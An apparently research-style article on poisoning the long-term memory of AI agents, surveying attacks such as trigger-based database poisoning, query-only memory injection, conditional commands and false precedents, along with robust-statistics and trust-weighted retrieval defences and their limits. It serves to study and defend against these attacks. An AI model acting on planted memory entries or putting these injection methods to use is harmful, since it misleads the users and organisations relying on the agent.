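# How long-lived agent memory should weigh, quarantine and forget possibly poisoned entries

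## How agent memory works and how false entries get into it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools to do things like open emails, search the web, run code or place orders. The model keeps nothing between sessions, so developers give the agent a memory, which is a store of text entries that it writes in one session and reads in later ones. These entries hold preferences, facts and records of earlier work. Memory poisoning means getting a false or harmful entry into that store. A poisoned entry is any entry that an attacker caused the agent to keep, whether it contains an instruction or only a false statement.

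Prompt injection, an older and better-known attack than memory poisoning, uses text planted in a document or web page to misdirect the agent while it reads. According to David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, the effect of prompt injection usually ends with the conversation, while a planted memory may resurface weeks later in a conversation that the attacker has no part in (O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*). OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, included memory and context poisoning as entry ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December of that year.

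Poisoned entries often look like sound ones. Defenders then have to limit what a few bad entries can do without knowing which ones they are.

### The memory cycle

Suppose an assistant handles purchasing for a company. In March the finance manager tells it that any order above $5,000 needs a director's approval, and the assistant writes a note of the rule. The memory software stores the note, perhaps after shortening it or merging it with others. In May an employee asks for $8,000 worth of laptops. Before the model starts on the request, the software retrieves the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. The model reads the limit and asks a director first. The cycle of writing, storing, retrieving and acting can then repeat, with new notes drawn from the May session.

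Now suppose the store also holds a note that an attacker planted earlier, which puts the limit at $9,000. If the software retrieves that note instead, the assistant places the order without asking anyone, even though the attacker did nothing in May.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the memory cycle with two functions. Before session t, the agent receives cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ), where Mₜ₋₁ is the current memory, xₜ is the user's request and ρ is the retrieval rule. After the session, the memory becomes Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ), where τₜ is the record of the session and U is whatever extracting, rewriting or merging the system does. The update is the weak point because τₜ mixes the user's words with text from web pages, emails and other tool results, and U takes all of it as input.

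Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, count six phases, because entries can also spread to other agents and someone may later have to delete them or roll back the store. They point out that when a system distils a poisoned note into a general lesson during storage, it may give the lesson a higher retrieval priority and more apparent authority than the note had. An agent's own summaries can be unreliable even without an attacker, because rewriting can drop details or turn a tentative claim into a firm one.

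### How similarity selects entries

A store can soon outgrow the prompt, and many systems therefore show the model only the k entries closest to the request. An embedding model makes the comparison possible. It is a neural network that converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects point in similar directions. The software then scores each entry by the cosine of the angle between its vector e and the query's vector q:

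cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For q = (3, 4) and e = (4, 3), the score is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers or more. The software sorts the entries by score and passes the top k, called the retrieved set, to the model.

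The formula uses only the two texts. A note with the true spending limit and a note with a false one share a subject and nearly all their words, so they score almost alike, and any small difference in score is unrelated to which is correct. Numbers are a particularly bad case. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models a question with a numerical condition and two answers that differed only in the number. The models ranked the right answer higher 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for chance. With four-digit integers, the size of the spending limit here, they did no better than chance.

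Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, found the same weakness with statements about drugs that were worded almost identically but stated different facts. The top-ranked result was correct only 20% of the time, no better than a random pick among the look-alikes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the right fact every time when thousands of them were put into its prompt at once, so reading was not the difficulty. They propose switching to exact lookup by subject and attribute whenever the candidates are too alike, which worked perfectly on their test. This would help less against poisoning, because a false spending limit has the same subject and attribute as the true one.

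An attacker who can choose an entry's wording can also raise its retrieval score. In *NONSENSE*, Gupta (2026) optimised strings only for similarity to a query. The strings had no coherent meaning, but across seven datasets and five retrieval models they often outscored the best passage that people had judged relevant. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an entry is about the question, and even weaker evidence that it is true.

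### Two measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent gives the attacker's answer or takes the attacker's action. Utility retained is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without attack. For example, an assistant that handles 90% of requests correctly without an attack and 81% with poisoned entries in its store retains 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.9 of its utility.

Neither number is enough alone, since an agent that ignores its memory is safe from poisoned entries but gets no benefit from having a memory. The utility retained ratio can also stay close to 1 while the agent gets worse, because a defence that throws away half of all notes lowers accuracy both with and without an attack. Clean accuracy should therefore be reported alongside it. Published studies also use "attack success rate" for different events, and some of the differences are large.

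### Three kinds of attacker

The most powerful attacker writes to the database directly. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, July 2024) studied this case, using the example of a knowledge base that draws on publicly editable pages. The attacker also has access to the embedding model, and uses it to search for a short trigger phrase that moves any request containing it into a separate region of the vector space, where the planted entries also sit. Requests with the trigger retrieve those entries, while other requests work as before.

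Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a medical-records agent. Poisoned entries made up less than 0.1% of the store, but they filled the whole retrieved set in 81.2% of triggered requests, and the attack achieved its final effect in 62.6%. The abstract's "over 80%" attack success is therefore the retrieval figure. Performance on ordinary requests barely changed. However, the attack requires someone to get the trigger into the victim's request.

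In March 2025, Dong, Xu and colleagues introduced MINJA in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The attack needs no database access, only what an ordinary user has. The attacker asks a normal-looking question about a victim, such as a particular patient, and appends reasoning that redirects the agent to a different patient. The agent repeats the redirection in its answer and stores the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question with less of that reasoning each time, until the store holds records in which a plain question leads straight to the wrong patient. When another user asks something similar, the agent retrieves those records as worked examples.

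Across three agents, which retrieved three to five records per query, 98.2% of the injection attempts succeeded and 76.8% of later victim queries produced the attacker's reasoning. The set-up favoured the attacker in two ways. All users shared one memory, which Dong and colleagues state as an assumption, and the stores were small, starting empty or with four records. The 30 to 50 ordinary queries mixed in with the attack did not concern the victim, so the attacker supplied nearly everything the store held on that point. Adding ordinary records sometimes weakened the attack. On one medical dataset the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of ordinary queries rose from 25 to 100, but on another medical dataset and a shopping task it stayed above 80%. *InjecMEM* (2026) has since reduced the attack to one interaction by an ordinary user, who again cannot read or edit the store.

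The weakest attacker controls only a web page, an email or a tool output that the agent reads. Much of the work from 2026 concerns this case. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier attacks as impractical because they need access to the memory store or to the agent itself, and so to the user's credentials. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) gives a hypothetical example, which it says is simplified from patterns in real research. An assistant processes a shared document with hidden instructions and does nothing unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant updates its memory with the attacker's content.

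An outsider can, in effect, gain the powers of an attacker who can write to the memory database. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of the ASI06 entry, describes such a flaw, which Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer cloned a code repository and approved the agent's suggestion to install the missing packages. The malicious payload then reached the agent's persistent memory and, through it, the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model treats as most authoritative. Anthropic closed that route by removing user memories from the system prompt.

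Any defence needs to account for what each attacker controls. Someone with database access chooses the exact text of an entry and can add several at once. An ordinary user has to get the agent to write the entry, but can see the replies and keep trying. An outsider can only plant text for the agent to read. The resulting entry depends on how the agent interprets that text, and the outsider usually doesn't see the result.

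### Write channels and attack classes

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, made the most systematic study of the outside attacker. They distinguish four channels through which an agent writes to long-term memory:

- Explicit instruction: some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as given.
- Standing policy: the developer's system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems useful, and the model judges what qualifies.
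- Compaction: when the prompt fills up or a session ends, the agent condenses the history into lasting notes.
- Experience to procedure: after finishing a task, the agent turns the steps it took into a reusable skill.

A false spending limit could enter memory by any of these routes. An email might contain an instruction to remember it, a supplier's document might mention it as company policy, several documents might repeat it until a summary includes it, or the assistant might complete an order and save a purchasing routine with no approval step.

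Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in six attack classes. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Their attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's content reached memory. A second figure gives the share of those successful writes that changed the agent's behaviour in a follow-up session. Each cell below shows the two figures in that order.

| Attack class | Method | Channel | OpenClaw | Hermes |
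|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Planted text orders the agent to remember something | Explicit instruction | 18% / 44% | 43% / 86% |
| Conditional command | The order takes effect once the user gives a common reply such as a yes | Explicit instruction | 68% / 14% | 76% / 93% |
| Salience-driven compaction | Repetition makes a claim look important enough to summarise | Compaction | 45% / 11% | 85% / 70% |
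| Policy-conformant fact | A false statement looks like useful knowledge | Standing policy | 8% / 6% | 65% / 42% |
| False precedent | An invented record describes a past success | Standing policy | 32% / 12% | 73% / 35% |
| Skill procedure | A harmful step enters a reusable skill | Experience to procedure | not applicable | 58% / 62% |

Multiplying the two rates gives roughly the attack success rate as usually defined. Averaged over the classes, it is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes, a much wider gap than the one between their write rates.

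Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' designs. Hermes saves more freely and condenses its memory at a threshold of only 2,200 characters. It also loads a snapshot of the store into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry can reach the model without ranking high in a similarity search. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Their main conclusion is that agents that write and read memory more freely are easier to poison. That seems right, but the two agents differ in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

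A larger limit of the study is that both agents ran on one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and other models may well behave differently. For email, Slack and web tasks, the planted text also arrived as a labelled block beside the user's request rather than through a real tool call. The ranking of the two agents is probably more reliable than the percentages.

### Instructions and false statements

Attack classes differ in whether they need instructions, regardless of the channel they use. Explicit and conditional commands contain instructions, some of which lie dormant until a later session supplies a trigger. Policy-conformant facts and false precedents can work without any, because the agent acts on these false entries for the same reason it acts on true ones.

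Defences against prompt injection look mainly for instructions. PromptArmor, the best of the four that Dash and colleagues tried, screens inputs with a 70-billion-parameter language model. It caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable patterns in the text (among which they count repetition) and 42.5% of those without. Retraining a smaller detector, PIGuard, on memory attacks raised its catch rate for attacks without such patterns from 18% to 47%. A filter that reads only the text probably can't do well on these attacks, because a false spending limit has the same grammar and tone as the true one, and telling them apart requires knowing the company's actual rule.

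### From one tool result to later sessions

MPBench checks one follow-up session. In November 2026 Yang and colleagues traced a poisoned item through much longer runs, with five memory systems and more recent models. Their benchmark appends one piece of planted text to one tool result, normally in the first session, and then lets the agent continue with ordinary tasks. An attack counts only if it succeeds in a later session, when the planted text can affect the agent only through memory.

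In tests with GPT-5.6 Luna where each run's tasks came from a single domain, such as banking or travel, four of the five systems stored the planted content in at least 97% of runs. Mem0, which has a language model extract facts from each session, stored it in 61%. The systems differed more in retrieval. A-MEM, which searches stored session notes, returned poisoned content in 90% of later tasks. Graphiti did so in 33%, since it returns relations between entities and can leave out planted text that it has stored in full. Retrieved content achieved the attacker's goal only about a quarter of the time, and less often with Mem0. Overall, the attack succeeded in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the system, and in 9% to 46% after a second model rewrote the planted text to suit each memory system.

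In all five systems, Yang and colleagues also found poisoned content in entries that the agent wrote or rewrote in later sessions, so deleting the original entry would not necessarily remove all of it.

Their last experiment comes closest to an assistant with months of use behind it, because they filled the memory with around 50 harmless conversations before a run of tasks across several domains. Competition from those entries reduced retrieval of the poisoned ones everywhere, and the attack succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks. It never succeeded with Letta, which had been the worst affected system under optimised attacks. But with Memora, the system behind the 5.3% figure, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of runs. A purchasing assistant that handles orders every day would give even a rarely retrieved note many chances to affect an order.

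## Bounded influence: what robust statistics offers a memory store

The methods of robust statistics limit how far a few wrong values can move a result, without needing to find them first. Wrong values are common even when nobody plants them. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected reports on industrial, medical and seismological data and concluded that 5–10% of the values in a typical data set are wrong. The field developed to handle accidents such as misplaced decimal points, but many of its guarantees also cover deliberately false values, because they hold whatever the wrong values are.

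### Contamination, influence and breakdown

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a simple description of such data, which statisticians now call Huber's contamination model:

F = (1 − ε)G + εH

Here ε is the contamination fraction. Each value is drawn from G, the distribution of good values, with probability 1 − ε, and from H, which can be any distribution, with probability ε. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses a harsher model, strong contamination, in which an adversary inspects all n values and then replaces up to εn of them.

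Strong contamination is a safer assumption for memory than Huber's model. An outsider who plants text in a web page can't see the store and can only add to it, much as in Huber's model, but a retrieved set has a fixed number of places, so every planted entry that gets in pushes another out.

Hampel's influence function measures the effect of a small amount of contamination at a single value x. Let T be a rule that turns a distribution into an estimate, such as the mean or the median, and let δₓ be the distribution with all its weight at x. Then

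IF(x) = lim (ε → 0) of [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

If T is the mean and F has mean μ, the contaminated mean is (1 − ε)μ + εx. Subtracting μ and dividing by ε gives IF(x) = x − μ, which grows without limit as x does. For the median m, the influence is 1/(2f(m)) for every x above m and −1/(2f(m)) for every x below it, no matter how far away x is, where f(m) is the density of the data at the median.

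*The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) describes the influence function as essentially a first derivative, so it is reliable only for small amounts of contamination. For larger amounts, we can use the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of contamination at which an attacker can push the estimate anywhere. *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971) defined it for sequences of estimators. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) also gives a version for finite samples, which is the smallest number of values an attacker must alter to move the estimate arbitrarily far, divided by the sample size n.

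Multiplying the influence by the contamination fraction ε gives a forecast of the damage. According to a rule of thumb in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (Hampel, 2005), the forecast is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. For the median, whose breakdown point is 50%, the forecast is very accurate up to 12.5% contamination and usable up to a little over 25%.

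### Fifteen prices, three of them false

Suppose the purchasing assistant has fifteen notes of what the company paid for its standard laptop. Twelve are true: $920, $940, $950, $965, $980, $990, $1,000, $1,005, $1,020, $1,040, $1,060 and $1,130. Their mean is $1,000. A supplier who wants the assistant to accept a higher quote planted the other three, each with a price of $2,000.

The mean of all fifteen is (12,000 + 6,000) / 15 = $1,200. The median is the eighth value in order, $1,005. A 20% trimmed mean drops the three lowest and three highest values and averages the remaining nine, which gives 9,190 / 9, or about $1,021.

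| Summary | True notes only | Three false notes at $2,000 | Three false notes at $20,000 | False notes out of fifteen that break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1,000 | $1,200 | $4,800 | 1 |
| 20% trimmed mean | $994 | $1,021 | $1,021 | 4 |
| Median | $995 | $1,005 | $1,005 | 8 |

If the assistant accepts any quote up to 10% above the usual price, the supplier can charge up to $1,320 when the usual price is calculated as a mean and up to about $1,106 when it is calculated as a median.

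A single false note can move the mean to any value. If the other fourteen values sum to S, an attacker who wants a mean of T sets the note to 15T − S. If two of the false notes stay at $2,000, S is $16,000, and a single note of $59,000 raises the mean to $5,000.

The median withstands seven false notes out of fifteen, because the middle value, the eighth in order, must still lie between the lowest and highest of the eight true values. If an eighth note is false, the attacker can choose the result. The trimmed mean fails with four false notes, because trimming removes only three values from the top and the fourth enters the average with a weight of one ninth.

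The median can withstand seven false notes, but they still affect it, and seven high ones can push it up to the highest true price. The three planted notes raise the median from $995 to $1,005 whether they claim $1,130 or $20,000. The supplier can therefore shift the median just as far with a believable figure, which a person checking the notes is less likely to question.

This protection loses little precision when the data are clean. Hampel puts the efficiency of a 10% trimmed mean at about 95% for normally distributed data, so it needs only slightly more data than the mean for the same precision. He also reanalyzes ten differences between two sleeping drugs that many textbooks had used as an example of normal data. The mean is 1.58 hours, but it falls to 1.24 without the largest value. The median of all ten is 1.30.

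Davies and Gather prove that no estimator can have a much higher breakdown point than the median if it rises by $100 whenever every value rises by $100. For n values, the limit is (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n, which is 8/15 here. The limit exists because when half the values in a sample are copies of the other half plus a huge constant, nothing in the data shows which half is the original.

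The limit disappears for rules that use outside knowledge of the possible range. For example, a ceiling of $1,500 in the assistant's code holds however many notes the attacker plants. A rule that always answers $1,000 also holds, with a breakdown point of 1, but it learns nothing from the data. A high breakdown point also gives little assurance against harm inside the permitted range. The attacker in the earlier example wanted a spending limit of $9,000 instead of $5,000, and both are plausible.

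### When each value is a long list of numbers

Taking the median of each coordinate separately is a poor way to start looking for poisoned entries among embedding vectors, because small errors add up across coordinates. If good values have a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, each median lands close to the truth, but an error of 0.1 in each of 1,024 coordinates puts the estimate 0.1 × √1,024 = 3.2 away from the true centre.

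Throwing out distant points doesn't protect the mean. In 1,024 dimensions a typical good point lies about √1,024 = 32 standard deviations from the centre, because it deviates a little in every coordinate. An attacker who controls 10% of the points can put them all at that distance in the same direction. Each is then no farther out than a typical good point, but together they shift the mean by 3.2 standard deviations.

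Diakonikolas and Kane explain the way out. Bad points can shift the mean a long way only if they push in roughly the same direction, and that raises the variance in that direction. In the example it rises from 1 to about 93. Filtering algorithms make use of this:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix, which describes the spread of the points in every direction.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance.
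3. If that variance is about what good data would produce, return the mean.
4. Otherwise remove or down-weight the points that lie furthest out in that direction, and start again.

Some good points go too, but the threshold ensures that more bad ones do.

According to Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, every method before 2016 either took time exponential in the dimension or had an error that grew with the dimension. Two research groups overcame this in 2016. For normally distributed data, the better of their results has an error of order

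√(d/n) + ε√(log(1/ε))

where d is the dimension. The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second is the attacker's contribution, which no longer depends on d. For data about which one knows only that the variance has a limit, the second term becomes √ε. Collecting more data doesn't remove it, because two slightly different true distributions can look identical after contamination. Such lower bounds return in the section on what no memory rule can guarantee.

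The method is now fast enough for large models. In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) built a version whose running time is nearly proportional to the size of the input. They used it to average gradients, the vectors of corrections used to train a neural network. It countered ten poisoning attacks and reduced accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack. Their proof requires that less than 1/12 of the inputs be contaminated, but the method still worked in experiments when 20% were.

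A retrieved set is far too small for this. With d = 1,024 and n = 15, the sampling term √(d/n) is about 8.3, more than twice the damage the attacker did in the example. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 100,000 entries on the same question.

Even with that many entries, the average embedding isn't the answer to any query. Filtering would probably miss a difference in spending limits, because notes with different limits have almost the same embedding. It might do better at finding a large group of similar planted entries across a whole store. However, ordinary notes also form groups by subject, and an algorithm that expects legitimate entries to form a single cluster could easily remove those groups.

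### The store and the retrieved set

The simple estimators are more promising for memory, but the contamination fraction has to be measured over the entries being combined, not the whole store. Suppose the supplier planted three of the store's 100,000 entries, or 0.003%. If the assistant looks up laptop prices and retrieves fifteen notes, including those three, 20% of the retrieved notes are false. If only five of the fifteen concern this laptop, the three false notes make up 60% of those five, and the median fails because most of its inputs are false.

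Huber's model doesn't fit a poisoned memory store because it assumes bad values are scattered at random. If 0.1% of a store were bad and retrieval drew fifteen entries at random, the chance of getting eight or more bad ones would be about 6 in 10²¹. Yet the attack by Chen and colleagues poisoned an even smaller share of the store and usually filled the entire retrieved set when the trigger was present. The attacker chooses which requests the poisoned entries match, so adding unrelated notes to the store doesn't dilute them.

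More true entries on the same question do help. If the assistant used every note about the laptop, an attacker would need twelve false notes to match the twelve true ones and break the median. A cap on retrieval lowers the number of false notes needed. If the assistant retrieves only fifteen entries, eight false notes that rank at the top leave seven places for true ones, and the attacker controls the median. Retrieving more entries raises the number again, but only if the extra ones are relevant and true.

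The results for the mean, median and trimmed mean carry over if n is the number of retrieved entries that bear on the question. A guarantee based on the fraction of poisoned entries in the whole store applies only to figures that software computes from the whole store, and agents rarely need such figures.

### Copies, summaries and changed facts

Statistical proofs usually assume that the good values are independent draws from one distribution, but memory entries are not. One email can produce a note, a line in a summary and a step in a saved routine. Yang and colleagues found poisoned content in entries that agents wrote in later sessions, so the attacker's share of a retrieved set can grow without further effort. True entries multiply in the same way, so twelve notes based on one invoice amount to only one confirmation of a price.

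The basic argument for the median still holds, because it uses only the order of the values and involves no probability. As long as true notes are in the majority, the median lies within their range. Part of the high-dimensional theory still holds too. Diakonikolas and Kane require the good points themselves to be stable, meaning that removing any small fraction of them barely changes their mean and variance. Enough independent draws will meet this condition with high probability, but other data could meet it as well. However, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to get steadily more accurate as entries accumulate.

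Counting sources instead of entries limits the influence of any one source. Suppose eight of the fifteen price notes come from one supplier's email and the other seven from seven separate orders. The supplier then controls the median of the fifteen notes. If the software first reduces each source to one value, only one of the eight values is false, and the median stays within the range of the true ones. This works only if the agent has a reliable record of where each note came from and the supplier can't pass off one email as eight.

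A robust summary can also suppress a correct entry when a fact changes. If the finance manager raises the spending limit from $5,000 to $8,000 in September, the store may hold a dozen notes with the old figure and one with the new. The median is still $5,000, so the summary suppresses the correct entry just as it would suppress a lie. Hampel gives a related warning about average income, where robust methods are the wrong tool because a few very large values are real and belong in the answer. A robust summary therefore suits repeated measurements of something stable, such as a typical price or delivery time, much better than it suits the current state of a rule.

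### Questions with one true entry

The finance manager may well have stated the original $5,000 limit only once. If the store holds one note with that limit and one planted note with $9,000, the median is $7,000, a limit that nobody set. A second planted $9,000 note raises the median to $9,000.

Many entries, such as a supplier's bank account, a delivery address or the name of the person who approves orders, can't be averaged or put in a meaningful order. The nearest equivalent of the median is the most frequent answer. Honest mistakes tend to differ from one another, so they are less likely to outvote the correct answer. But an attacker can make every planted entry agree, and two identical false entries outvote one true one.

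In this case, it is mainly the impossibility result that still applies, and the reasoning behind Davies and Gather's bound carries over directly. If there is one note on each side, swapping the labels "true" and "false" leaves the same two notes in the store. A rule that uses only the notes' content has to give the same answer both times, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. Breaking the tie requires information from outside the content, such as who supplied each note, whether that source has been right before, or a limit fixed in code. Robust statistics alone can therefore do little for many of the entries that an attacker would most like to change.

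### A language model is not a median

Even when fifteen notes are relevant and most are true, most agents don't compute a median. The language model reads all the notes together and writes an answer, and there is no known limit on how much one note can change it. Besides getting too much weight, one note can change how the model interprets the others. Suppose a planted entry says that all laptop prices recorded before June leave out a compulsory $900 licence fee. The entry contains no instruction, yet a model that believes it will add $900 to the other fourteen prices. One value can't change the others in an estimator such as the median, because each enters the calculation separately.

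Tests don't supply the missing limit, because a low attack success rate describes only the attacks someone tried, whereas a breakdown point covers every possible set of false values.

A developer can recover the guarantee by computing the median in ordinary code instead of in the model. The model reads each note separately and returns a price, and the code sorts the fifteen prices and takes the eighth. A poisoned note can then corrupt only its own price, so the median tolerates up to seven poisoned notes. True notes that the model misreads also count toward the seven, so if it misreads two, the median tolerates only five poisoned ones. Voting over answers from random subsets of the notes, covered in a later section, extends this idea from single values to whole answers.

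The separation also keeps true notes from usefully changing the meaning of others. If the company really had left a licence fee out of its older records, an assistant that reads each note on its own would miss the correction.

A limit on influence also leaves room for slow attacks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack on training might succeed without biasing any single step by much. Memory has the same weakness when an agent's decisions become new entries. If a supplier quotes 5% above the median each time and the assistant records the quotes it accepts, the supplier can raise the usual price with each order without planting a false note.

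## Trust weights in retrieval and in belief updates

When a store holds one true and one false note about the spending limit, choosing between them requires information from outside the notes. A simple way to supply some is a trust weight, a number that sets how much an entry may count, usually based on where it came from. For example, a note of the finance manager's own words might get 0.7, and a note taken from an incoming email might get 0. Velida's *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* covers OWASP's guidelines on memory poisoning, one of which is to weight retrieval by trust.

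Software can use trust weights to rank entries for retrieval, or to decide how far a new claim should change a stored belief. In both cases the weight reduces the effect of a single planted entry. The formula determines whether it also limits the combined effect of many planted entries.

### Ranking by similarity plus trust

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, studied Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's own company develops. Aegis first fetches a candidate pool, a set of matching entries larger than it needs, and then ranks the pool by a weighted sum. Three of the five terms concern an entry's past usefulness, its age and other details of its origin. If these are equal for the entries under comparison, the score comes down to

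score(m) = w_s · sim(q, m) + w_t · τ(m)

where sim is the cosine similarity between query and entry, τ is the entry's trust weight, and the coefficients w_s and w_t set how much similarity and trust count. The trust weight depends only on the channel. It is 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages, tool output and other agents, 0.5 for unknown ones, 0.7 for internal ones such as the user's conversation, and up to 1 for the system itself. Aegis makes no judgement about whether an entry is true.

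Because the terms add up, enough similarity can always make up for missing trust. Suppose an internal entry has similarity s and an untrusted one has similarity s + a. The internal entry ranks higher while

w_s · s + w_t · 0.7 > w_s · (s + a)

which simplifies to

a < 0.7 · w_t / w_s

In general, trusted content ranks higher only while the attacker's similarity advantage is below w_t times the trust gap, divided by w_s. (The sentence introducing this formula in Karunanidhi's paper reverses the inequality, but a figure caption states it correctly.) Aegis shipped with w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15, so the limit was 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175. Karunanidhi also tried w_s = 0.45 and w_t = 0.35, which raise the limit to 0.245 / 0.45 = 0.544. False entries worded like the question had a similarity advantage of 0.32 over the true evidence, so they should outrank it under the shipped weights but not under the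 second pair.

Suppose the purchasing assistant's memory holds a manager's note giving the $5,000 limit, with a similarity of 0.55 to the question, and a planted note giving $9,000, with a similarity of 0.87. With the shipped coefficients, the true note scores 0.33 + 0.105 = 0.435 and the planted note scores 0.522, so the planted note ranks higher. With the raised coefficients, the true note ranks higher, scoring 0.4925 against 0.3915.

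### What the weights did to accuracy

Karunanidhi tested this on LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the evidence for each question in about 50 sessions of chat history. For each of 120 questions, a language model made up a plausible wrong answer and three short exchanges that stated it in the question's words. These 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the store. They contained no instructions or triggers and were not optimised against the retriever. Aegis labelled them untrusted and the genuine conversation internal. Its write-time screening, which a later section covers, stopped none of them. For each question, Aegis then retrieved fifteen entries, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from those alone.

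| Store and trust coefficient | Accuracy | Planted share of the retrieved set | Planted entry ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted entries | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Planted entries, trust ignored | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Planted entries, w_t = 0.15 (shipped) | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Planted entries, w_t = 0.35 (raised) | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

Without a trust term, the memory retained 35% of its utility. A planted share of 20% is three entries out of fifteen, so every planted entry reached the model. The shipped setting removed none of them, and its gain in accuracy is well within chance. The raised setting increased retained utility to 56%, but an average of 1.3 planted entries still reached the model. Accuracy stayed far below 0.850 even when planted entries almost never ranked first.

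In this test, only planted entries carried the untrusted label, so the label revealed which entries were planted. Karunanidhi built two more stores to remove that advantage. In the first, about a fifth of the harmless entries also carried the untrusted label, which made roughly 94% of the untrusted entries harmless. The raised setting still increased accuracy, from 0.317 with trust ignored to 0.700. Karunanidhi points out that this overstates the benefit, because none of the harmless entries labelled untrusted held evidence for an answer, so excluding them only removed distractions.

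The second store had no planted entries, but the entries with the answers were labeled untrusted. Accuracy fell from 0.858 with trust ignored to 0.042 at the raised setting. Aegis retrieved no entries with the right evidence for any of the 120 questions. The model declined to answer in 96% of cases, which is a safer failure than stating something false, but the memory was useless.

A store in which all the evidence is untrusted is an extreme case, but the loss should be roughly proportional to the untrusted share. By Karunanidhi's arithmetic, if 10% of the evidence arrives through untrusted channels, about 10% of the answerable questions are lost. The share could be much larger for a purchasing assistant, since quotes, invoices and delivery dates mostly come by email. Suppose one email is the only record of a delivery date and has a similarity of 0.80 to the question. At the raised coefficients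 it scores 0.36, and any internal note with a similarity above 0.26 ranks above it, so fifteen loosely related notes are enough to keep it from being retrieved.

### Honest entries with the same label

The raised setting let some planted entries through in one test and blocked all the honest untrusted evidence in the other. Both results follow from the formula, which applies the same penalty to every untrusted entry. Similarity alone then decides how untrusted entries rank against each other, and an attacker writes entries to score high on similarity.

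Suppose an honest untrusted entry's similarity exceeds that of the fifteenth-best trusted entry by g, and a planted entry's similarity exceeds the honest entry's by a. The honest entry stays in the retrieved set while the margin is below g, and the planted entry stays while the margin is below g + a. A margin between g and g + a is the worst choice because it excludes the honest entry and keeps the planted one, and no margin keeps the honest entry while excluding the planted one.

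A more modest aim would be to rank trusted evidence above planted entries while keeping both, and honest untrusted entries, in the retrieved set. That requires a margin above a and below g. Karunanidhi concludes that no setting is usable, but measured only two. Coefficients of about 0.55 and 0.25 would put the margin close to 0.32, and a slightly larger w_t might be enough against this attack. It is unlikely to remain enough, because the false entries were written in a single pass, and the meaningless strings in Gupta's experiments show how much similarity an attacker can gain by optimising. The planted entries would also still reach the model.

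*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a similar idea on a smaller scale, with a compatible result. It adjusts retrieval scores by fixed reliability values for each type of source. On 120 health documents, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but the average for adversarial documents retrieved fell only from 0.32 to 0.28. Trust weights can clearly improve ordinary search results while doing little to stop an attacker.

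### A cap on untrusted entries

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the trust term with a quota that would cap untrusted entries' share of the retrieved set and reserve some places for them. Planted entries could then not exceed the cap by scoring higher on similarity, and internal notes could not completely crowd out an honest email. Karunanidhi acknowledges having neither built nor tested this.

The cap would have to be tight. In Karunanidhi's own test, the three planted entries made up exactly 20% of the retrieved set, so a 20% cap would have admitted them all. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) expected the layered defence in *TriShieldRAG* to hold as long as fewer than half of the retrieved documents were planted, but the measured limits on three document collections were 21%, 25% and 56%. The attack succeeded on 13% of questions when one document in five was planted, and on 42% when two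 in five were. An effective cap may therefore allow only one untrusted entry in fifteen.

A quota with one place for untrusted content also helps honest untrusted entries only on questions that nobody is attacking. The most similar untrusted entry takes that place, and during an attack that is probably the planted one. The supplier's genuine email is then left out, as it was under the raised trust coefficient.

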